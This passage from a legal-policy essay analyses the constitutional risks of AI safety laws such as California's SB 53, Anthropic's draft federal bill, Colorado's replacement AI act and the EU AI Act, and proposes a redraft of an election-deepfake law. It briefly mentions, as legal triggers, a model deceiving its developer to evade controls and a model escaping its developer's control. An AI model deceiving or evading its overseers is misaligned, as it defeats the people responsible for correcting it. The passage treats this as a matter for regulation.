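Incident-reporting duties are safer from a free-speech challenge than risk-assessment duties because incident reports mostly describe events that have already happened. A developer generally has 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, such as a theft of a model's weights that leads to injury. The deadline is 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies already have to report workplace injuries, aviation accidents and data breaches, and courts seldom treat these requirements as a free-speech problem.

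SB 53 requires more judgment from developers when a model deceives its developer to evade controls. This counts as an incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could object to having to decide whether the deception shows that risk. A legislature could avoid the objection by requiring developers to report the deception regardless of the risk it shows.

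Reports and audits can also expose trade secrets. According to PPC Land, xAI claims that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes xAI's claim that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a government can owe compensation if it discloses secret data after promising confidentiality. SB 53 reduces this risk by letting developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish and by exempting incident reports from public-records requests.

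Whistleblower rules are the least vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because they restrict retaliation, which is conduct rather than speech. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, and its limits on retaliation apply whatever the employer thinks about AI risk.

California barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings held to share the employer's views on politics or religion. In October 2026, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Judge Tallman upheld an injunction against that law because it applied only if the employer had communicated certain messages. A whistleblower law would have the same defect if, for example, it gave extra protection to employees of companies that publicly dismissed AI safety.

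Audit requirements mainly raise a Fourth Amendment question about searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court allows warrantless inspections more readily in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, but frontier AI is unlikely to qualify yet. An audit law could satisfy *Patel* by letting a developer seek such a review before handing over its records.

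Anthropic's draft bill relies on private evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and they would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. A visit from an evaluator the company has hired looks less like a police search. But if the law made the company publish the evaluator's opinion of its safety, the compelled-speech problem would return.

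### Whether a model is speech

A law that stops a developer from releasing a model raises a different free-speech argument, one that began with disputes over encryption. In the 1990s federal export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a license to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that his source code was protected expression and that the license requirement gave officials too much power over its publication. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again.

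Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government can regulate what code makes computers do, subject to intermediate scrutiny.

These cases help a developer that wants to publish a model's code more than one that wants to publish its weights. Programmers can learn Bernstein's method by reading his code, but people don't learn ideas by reading the long lists of numbers that make up a model's weights. Researchers do study and modify published weights, so a judge might protect the release of weights as part of scientific communication. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access has a weaker claim under either case, because it publishes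 no code.

A developer could argue that its model's output is speech. Character Technologies did so in *Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's suicide. Judge Conway did not accept the argument at that stage, because the company had not explained why a model's words should count as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. The argument from users' rights may be stronger for developers, because it doesn't require a court to decide whether a model itself can express a message.

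Supporters of safety rules reply that these rules regulate conduct rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state's reason had nothing to do with them. In the same way, a rule against releasing a model that hacks into power stations is based on what the model does, even though the rule also keeps people from using the model to write poems.

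The argument that these duties regulate conduct rather than speech works better for some dangers than for others. A cyberattack carried out by an AI agent is plainly conduct. A model that explains how to make a pathogen causes harm through the information it gives, so a ban based on that danger depends on the content of the output and might face a stricter test. Such a ban could still survive, since the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), even though it restricted speech based on its content.

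### A license or a court order

Legislators could bar anyone from releasing a frontier model until an agency licenses it. This is ordinary regulation, like the approval of a new drug, unless the model is speech. In that case, the license requirement is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, which courts almost never accept. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, go to court and carry the burden of proof.

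Anthropic's draft, a confidential text that Politico published on October 16, 2026, puts the burden of proof on the government. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

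The two approaches can produce opposite results. Suppose evaluators estimate a 2% chance that criminals will use a new model within a year to release a pathogen that kills 5,000 people, an expected toll of 100 deaths. A licensing agency could refuse approval until the developer reduced the risk. Under the draft, a judge might well decide that a 2% chance spread over a year is not imminent. If the developer then published the weights, no later order could recall every copy.

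Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. That could happen if courts read the word "only" in the draft as limiting powers the government already has, such as export controls. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite a separate passage on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

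The draft is about as constitutionally safe as a bar on release can be. It would have a good chance of being upheld even if judges treated models as speech, since preventing an imminent mass killing is as compelling an interest as a government can have. But it is this safe because it excludes most of the cases in which regulators would want to act. A middle course would let an agency order a short delay and then require it to persuade a judge that the risk was substantial, though not necessarily imminent.

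The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer can challenge the decision in court, where the main issue would be whether it was proportionate.

### "Catastrophic risk" and "reasonable care"

A challenger could also call these laws too vague. Judge Smith rejected the children's design code's ban on using a child's data in a way that is "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. California gave the example of connecting a child with an abuser, but Smith asked whether sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings would also count. Requiring that a business have "reason to know" of the harm did not fix the vagueness, because it was unclear what counted as harm.

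SB 53 does better on this point because people can count deaths, serious injuries and dollars. The word "material" is less certain, because the law does not say whether a chance of one in a thousand or one in a million is enough. This matters little for the framework, since each developer states its own thresholds. It would matter much more if the law punished developers for creating a catastrophic risk, because they would have to guess the threshold that a prosecutor or jury would choose.

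Some proposals have taken that approach. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against critical harms. New York's original RAISE Act barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

A challenger could compare these phrases to "the best interests of children", another standard in the design code. Family courts have used it for generations, but Smith found it too vague for data rules because a business would have to apply it in advance to every child at once. Developers must likewise judge in advance how millions of people might misuse a model, with few accepted practices to follow.

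A civil duty to take reasonable care over a model's security would probably survive a vagueness challenge. Courts have applied reasonable care to railways, medicines and aircraft while each was new, and to conduct that affects millions of people. They also allow more vagueness in rules on business conduct than in rules on speech. The same wording would be more likely to be struck down in a criminal statute, or in a rule about what a model may tell its users. A legislature could reduce the risk by providing that a developer that follows a named technical standard has taken reasonable care.

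### The duties ranked by legal exposure

The ranking below estimates the chance, from highest to lowest, that a court would block each duty if a well-prepared company challenged it in the Ninth Circuit. It leaves out preemption and interstate commerce, which could affect any of these duties in a state law.

1. *Publishing opinions about risk, or reasons for a change of policy.* The Ninth Circuit has blocked three comparable requirements since 2024.
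2. *Licensing before release.* Everything depends on whether a model is speech. A developer that wants to publish its weights has the best case.
3. *Publishing a safety framework.* It describes a company's own practices, but on a subject the state has chosen.
4. *Outside audits.* A chance to object beforehand answers most of the search problem. Publishing the auditor's opinion would move this duty up the list.
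5. *Publishing facts about a model.* The main uncertainty is xAI's appeal. If the Ninth Circuit decides that training-data summaries are not commercial speech, this duty would become about as exposed as the framework.
6. *A bar on release by court order.* The standard of proof in Anthropic's draft would satisfy most judges, and the government would rarely meet it.
7. *Reporting incidents to the government.* The reports cover past events, and many other industries file similar ones.
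8. *Protecting whistleblowers.* The rule limits retaliation and leaves the employer free to say what it likes.

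## Drafting devices that keep a statute valid and current

A legislature can reduce many of these risks by wording a duty differently. But the wording that best protects a statute in court may not last longest as technology changes, and scholars disagree about which wording lasts.

### The dispute over neutral drafting

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for general rules over technology-specific ones. He says that since the printing press, people have greeted new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his view, lawmakers can't know enough about a fast-moving field to write good detailed rules, and large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Agencies then struggle to update those rules because each revision requires a long and legally risky procedure, a problem called ossification. Dickinson would rely mainly on tort, contract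 and criminal law. He is arguing for fewer new laws as well as technology-neutral wording, but a legislature could adopt neutral wording without passing fewer laws.

Crootof and Ard argue that technology-neutral wording also helps legislators who disagree about particular cases agree on a broad aim, and that it lets companies choose how to comply. Rwanda, for example, sets a safety standard for civilian drones and leaves manufacturers to work out how to meet it.

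Bennett Moses thinks that neutral wording alone can't cope with technical change, because drafters would have to predict how technology will develop. A lawmaker in 1800 had no reason to think "mother" was ambiguous, since one woman could not yet carry another's genetic child. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, the only way to prevent interference was to keep stations from sharing a frequency. Engineers later found other ways. Congress could have stated only the goal of avoiding interference, but that would not have told a station in 1927 what to do. She concludes that a legal system can be technology-neutral if its agencies and courts keep its rules up to date, but a statute alone usually can't.

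Paul Ohm, a law professor, argued in 2010 that surveillance law should be technology-specific. Such a law in effect expires when the technology changes. Crootof and Ard quote his example of a law about telephones, which stops being useful to the police when people move to the internet. The police must then ask the legislature for a new power, so elected representatives have to reconsider how much surveillance they want.

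The history of pen registers partly supports him, but it also shows that a gap in the law can force a vote without prompting careful thought. A pen register records the numbers someone dials, and police can use one without the evidence they would need for a search warrant. Congress wrote the statute for telephones and had to vote again to make it expressly cover internet addressing data. It did so in the Patriot Act, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when few members wanted a long debate.

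Congress can also leave a gap open. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, argues that forty years of technical change have exposed gaps and inconsistencies in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, and recommends technology-neutral rules. Ohm's argument works best for a statute that gives the government a power, because the government has to go without that power until the legislature acts. If a statute protects people, as frontier-AI laws are meant to, they lose the protection in the meantime.

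Crootof and Ard argue that neither technology-neutral nor technology-specific rules should be the default. They favor neutral rules when lawmakers know little about the size of a problem, or when there is no agreed definition of the technology, as with robots. They favor specific rules when people need to know exactly what is forbidden, as in criminal law, or when technologies pose different dangers, as motorcycles and tractors do. Specific rules can also limit how far officials and companies stretch the text. Both kinds have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. A neutral law that applies badly can make legislators think they have already dealt with the problem. A specific law can stay in force after its purpose is gone, like New York's rule that public elevators must have a seat for the operator.

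### Narrowing a statute so that it survives in court

A statute can make actual harm an element, so that the claimant or prosecutor must prove that someone suffered an injury, as in fraud and defamation. This brings the law closer to the recognized exceptions to free-speech protection, but it prevents the state from acting before harm occurs. It also makes claims harder to prove, since it is difficult to show, for example, that one fake video changed an election. A legislature can reduce both problems by accepting intent to cause harm as an alternative, as Congress did in the Take It Down Act.

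*A statute can limit who may sue.* If only the injured person can sue, strangers can't use the law to harass a speaker. But enforcement depends on whether that person has the money and patience to sue. A candidate who wins despite a fake may prefer not to, and the voters it deceived have no claim. Giving the power to sue to one public official avoids this problem but makes enforcement depend on that official's budget and politics.

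*Severable tiers.* A drafter can divide a law into tiers so that a court may strike down one and keep the others. Most such laws include a clause saying the tiers are separable, but AB 2839's clause saved none of that law. California courts ask whether the remaining text is "complete in itself" and whether the legislature would have wanted it alone, so each tier needs its own purpose, definitions and remedy. Some drawbacks are political. A court may leave in force a fragment that would never have won a majority, and legislators may take more risks with one tier because they expect the others to survive.

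### Letting a statute change with the technology

*A general definition with examples.* Bennett Moses notes that drafters often use a familiar word as shorthand for a wider idea, such as "document" for any preserved communication. She suggests stating the wider idea and adding an expressly incomplete list of examples. A deepfake law could cover "a realistic false recording made by any means, such as an AI-generated video or a performance by an impersonator". The examples make the law clear now, and the general words cover later methods. But judges often read general words in light of the examples beside them, so if the list named only software, a court might decide that an impersonator falls outside the law.

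*Thresholds that an agency may revise.* The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, a regulation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

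The Commission has been slow to use this power. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that dozens of models would soon cross the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and governments had urged one. Some caution is reasonable, because developers plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply.

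Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology has only an advisory role. Starting by January 1, 2027, it must report each year on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the legislature must pass a bill to change them. This keeps elected representatives in control but is slow. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by about two-thirds between a January report and a law that takes effect the next January.

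A statute can require or reward compliance with a technical standard that engineers maintain. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for instance, offered a defense to companies that corrected a violation and followed the latest version of a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Referring to the latest version keeps a law current without a vote, but it lets the people who write the standard change what the law requires in practice, and they often work for the regulated companies. Some state courts also object if a private body's future decisions automatically become law. A drafter can reduce both problems by treating the standard as one way to comply, as Colorado did, and letting companies prove compliance in other ways.

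*Sunset and review clauses.* A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The government's power to collect business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on an extension. A sunset clause in a frontier-AI law would let opponents end the law by blocking a single renewal bill.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the Librarian of Congress considers exemptions. Without an exemption the ban stays in force, so people who want to use the works have to persuade the Librarian to grant one. By 2021 this process had produced exemptions for fourteen classes of works, according to Crootof and Ard, though they cite scholars who think it serves the public poorly.

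A review clause only requires somebody to reconsider the law, and officials can ignore the result. Reviews work better when an outside event makes them hard to avoid. In the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* (2014), William Robinson describes a European regulation of 1958 that lists the official languages. Its title still referred to the long-superseded European Economic Community, but the list was current because lawmakers had amended it whenever countries joined. A frontier-AI law could similarly require a review when a model below the compute threshold first shows dangerous abilities on a named test.

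### What American agencies can still update

When Bennett Moses recommended in 2007 that agencies keep statutes current, she relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress could write a general word and expect the agency to adjust its meaning as technology changed. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

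Since *Loper Bright*, vague wording has been a poor way to keep a federal statute flexible, but an agency can still update a rule if Congress expressly gives it the power. Suppose a federal law covers "advanced AI models" without defining them. A judge could reject the agency's definition simply because another reading was better. If Congress instead wrote that the agency "shall by rule raise or lower the compute threshold" and listed the evidence it must consider, a judge would mainly check that the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons.

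Congress must also give the agency some guidance, because the Constitution doesn't let Congress hand over its lawmaking power entirely. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers objected to a charge on telecommunications companies for which Congress had not set a rate or a maximum. The charge pays for service in rural areas, schools and poor households. The Court upheld the scheme, 6 to 3, because Congress had specified whom the money should help and limited the agency to raising what was sufficient for that purpose. It also allowed a private company to calculate the figures, because the agency made the final decision. By the same reasoning, if Congress stated the danger a compute threshold was meant to identify, it could probably let an agency adjust the threshold with advice from a private standards body.

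Agency rules have also become easier to attack because *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024) extended the time for challenges, as Ohm (2025) notes in *Focusing Privacy Law*. The usual six-year limit now runs from the date a rule injures the challenger, so a company founded in 2034 could contest a threshold that an agency set in 2027. Ohm sees the Court's recent decisions as a reason for Congress to write narrower laws and settle the details itself. Such laws would be more secure in court, but their details would go out of date sooner.

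These decisions concern federal agencies. State constitutions and state courts determine how much a legislature can delegate to a body such as California's Department of Technology.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union amended its AI Act before some of the main requirements applied. The act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Companies were due to meet detailed requirements for most of these uses from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed those requirements to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI built into products such as toys, which now apply from August 2, 2028.

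Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amendment as a response to acknowledged problems in implementing the act. The main problem was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance. Relying on those standards was a sensible drafting device, but it made the timetable depend on committees the drafters did not control.

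The same law also tightened the act. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The ban on nonconsensual intimate images addresses the same abuse as Minnesota's nudification law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause, though White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amendment also eased requirements for certain categories of business.

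### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never applied to anyone. It would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. The legislature first postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Then, within about five weeks, a lawsuit froze it and legislators replaced it:

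- *April 9.* xAI sued to block the act.
- *April 24.* The U.S. Justice Department joined xAI's side. LawFuel calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that provisions meant to promote diversity violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.
- *April 27.* A federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, xAI would wait for the final rules on the act or its replacement before asking for an injunction, and the attorney general would not enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on that request.
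- *May 14.* Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

No court had decided whether the 2024 act was valid. The lawsuit probably hurried the revision but didn't start it. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that consumer and industry groups had negotiated for years, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new text to the report of a bipartisan committee.

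The statute replacing Colorado's AI Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers "automated decision making technology" that materially influences an important decision about a consumer. Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement* explains that a company must tell people before using such a tool, explain an unfavorable result and offer human review. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the new statute drops the duty to take care against discrimination.

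PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that Colorado's new law shifts attention from the technology to its results. That is only partly right, because coverage still depends on the type of technology and how much it influences a decision. New York City's hiring law has a similar test, which lets an employer avoid an audit by giving a score less weight. Colorado's draft rules include a presumption about when a tool has material influence, which could make this harder. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the state to narrow the presumption, arguing that it went beyond the statute.

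### Adaptability or capture

Revising a law before it applies can be a sign of learning or a sign that the regulated companies have captured the process. Colorado offers evidence for both. The lopsided vote suggests broad agreement, and consumers kept the right to an explanation and a human review. But in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt and that consumers can't sue. It also points out that Polis had publicly supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In October, EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules, while Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules.

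The legislature could not have learned from experience, because it had only predictions of what the 2024 act would cost and no record of whether the act reduced discrimination. Crenshaw complained that the state had not published a quantitative estimate of the new rules' costs either. Without such evidence, the result was likely to depend on who could press their predictions hardest, and the federal government supported the business groups. This looks more like political pressure than adaptation, though it does not prove capture.

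Europe's revision is easier to defend. The missing standards were an obstacle that anyone could verify, most of the postponed duties remain in the act, and lawmakers added bans that bind the industry. The risk is that companies will expect another delay and stop preparing.

The Colorado case also counts against Ohm's 2025 suggestion that narrow laws might attract less corporate lobbying than general ones. Colorado's 2024 act, which he had named as an example of a law focused on particular uses, drew intense opposition, perhaps because it covered so many kinds of employer and lender. Crootof and Ard worry about the opposite danger, that a narrow law will pass unnoticed because only the affected industry cares. They cite the lighter rules that California created for Uber and Lyft in 2013 after heavy lobbying. A legislature therefore can't prevent capture just by choosing how specific to make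 a law. It could make capture easier to detect by collecting data from the day the law applies and publishing them before any major revision.

### AB 2839 rewritten

AB 2839's core ban applied to fake media "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and Judge Mendez suggested narrower versions when he struck it down. A redraft based on his suggestions, with some of the devices described above, could read:

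1. *Voting.* No one may knowingly publish a false statement about when, where or how to vote, who may vote, or whether voting in one election affects the right to vote in another, with intent to keep someone from casting a valid vote. The attorney general may seek a civil penalty. A voter who loses a vote because of the statement may sue for damages.
2. *Candidates.* A candidate may sue anyone who publishes a false recording of the candidate that a reasonable person would take as authentic, if the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth and it caused actual harm to the candidate's reputation.
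3. *Means.* Sections 1 and 2 apply to any means of publication or production, such as an AI-generated recording, an edited video, an impersonator's performance or, for section 1, a printed notice.
4. *Separate purposes.* Section 1 protects access to the vote and section 2 protects reputation. Each remains in force if a court invalidates the other.

The two versions treat the same conduct quite differently:

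| Content | AB 2839 | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice of a candidate says that people who vote in the primary can't vote in November | Probably covered | Covered by section 1 if the speaker meant to stop people voting |
| A printed notice gives the wrong election date | Probably not covered | Covered by section 1 on the same condition |
| Kohls's Harris parody, posted without a label | Covered, on Mendez's reading | Covered only if Harris proves every element of section 2, including actual harm |
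| A fake video shows unidentifiable workers destroying ballots | Covered if likely to undermine confidence in the result | Not covered |
| A fake confession by a candidate appears two days before the vote | Covered, and any recipient may sue | Only the candidate may sue, after suffering harm |

The redraft is much safer in court. A false election date is unlawful whichever candidate it helps, so section 1 doesn't favor a viewpoint. A speaker can check the date before publishing, but nobody can reliably predict how a parody will affect a campaign. Satirists don't have to label their work, and strangers can't sue them. A court could still apply strict scrutiny because section 1 singles out speech about voting, but the state could point to a direct connection between the lie and a lost vote.

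The redraft does not cover the fake ballot video, which may be the most dangerous item in the table, because nobody has lost a vote or a reputation. The fake confession can still influence the election before a judge hears the case. Section 2 also adds little to existing defamation law, so most of the redraft's practical value is in section 1. A legislature could add a third tier on fake footage of election workers and equipment, though a court might strike down that tier and leave the rest in force.

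Section 1 had to go beyond the examples Mendez gave of facts a law could cover, which were the time, date, place and manner of voting. The New Hampshire robocall did not clearly misstate any of these. It implied that voting in January would use up a person's vote for November, so the redraft mentions the effect of one election on another. Mendez also suggested a law limited to speech that actually interferes with voting. Section 1 requires actual interference only for damages, because the three New Hampshire voters who sued over the robocall had recognized it as fake and voted anyway.

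That addition illustrates the conflict between precision and breadth. A closed list protects section 1 from a vagueness claim, but somebody will eventually invent a lie that the list omits, such as a fake message that a voter's mailed ballot has already arrived. Adding "or any other matter relevant to voting" would cover that message, but also a great deal of ordinary political argument.

The conflict is milder for section 3. A drafter can describe the means broadly without making the offense vague, because a speaker who knows that a statement is false doesn't need to know whether the law calls the software AI. The statute has to describe the lie, the intent and the harm precisely. The CFAA does nearly the reverse, defining "computer" at length but leaving "authorization" undefined.

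This solution only partly works for frontier-AI laws, because they impose duties before anyone has been harmed. They need a precise trigger, such as a compute threshold, and such triggers go out of date. An agency can reasonably revise the threshold, since this only changes which companies must assess their models. Letting election officials add new falsehoods to section 1 would be far riskier, because they would be choosing which political statements to punish. Requiring the legislature to amend that list is worth the delay.
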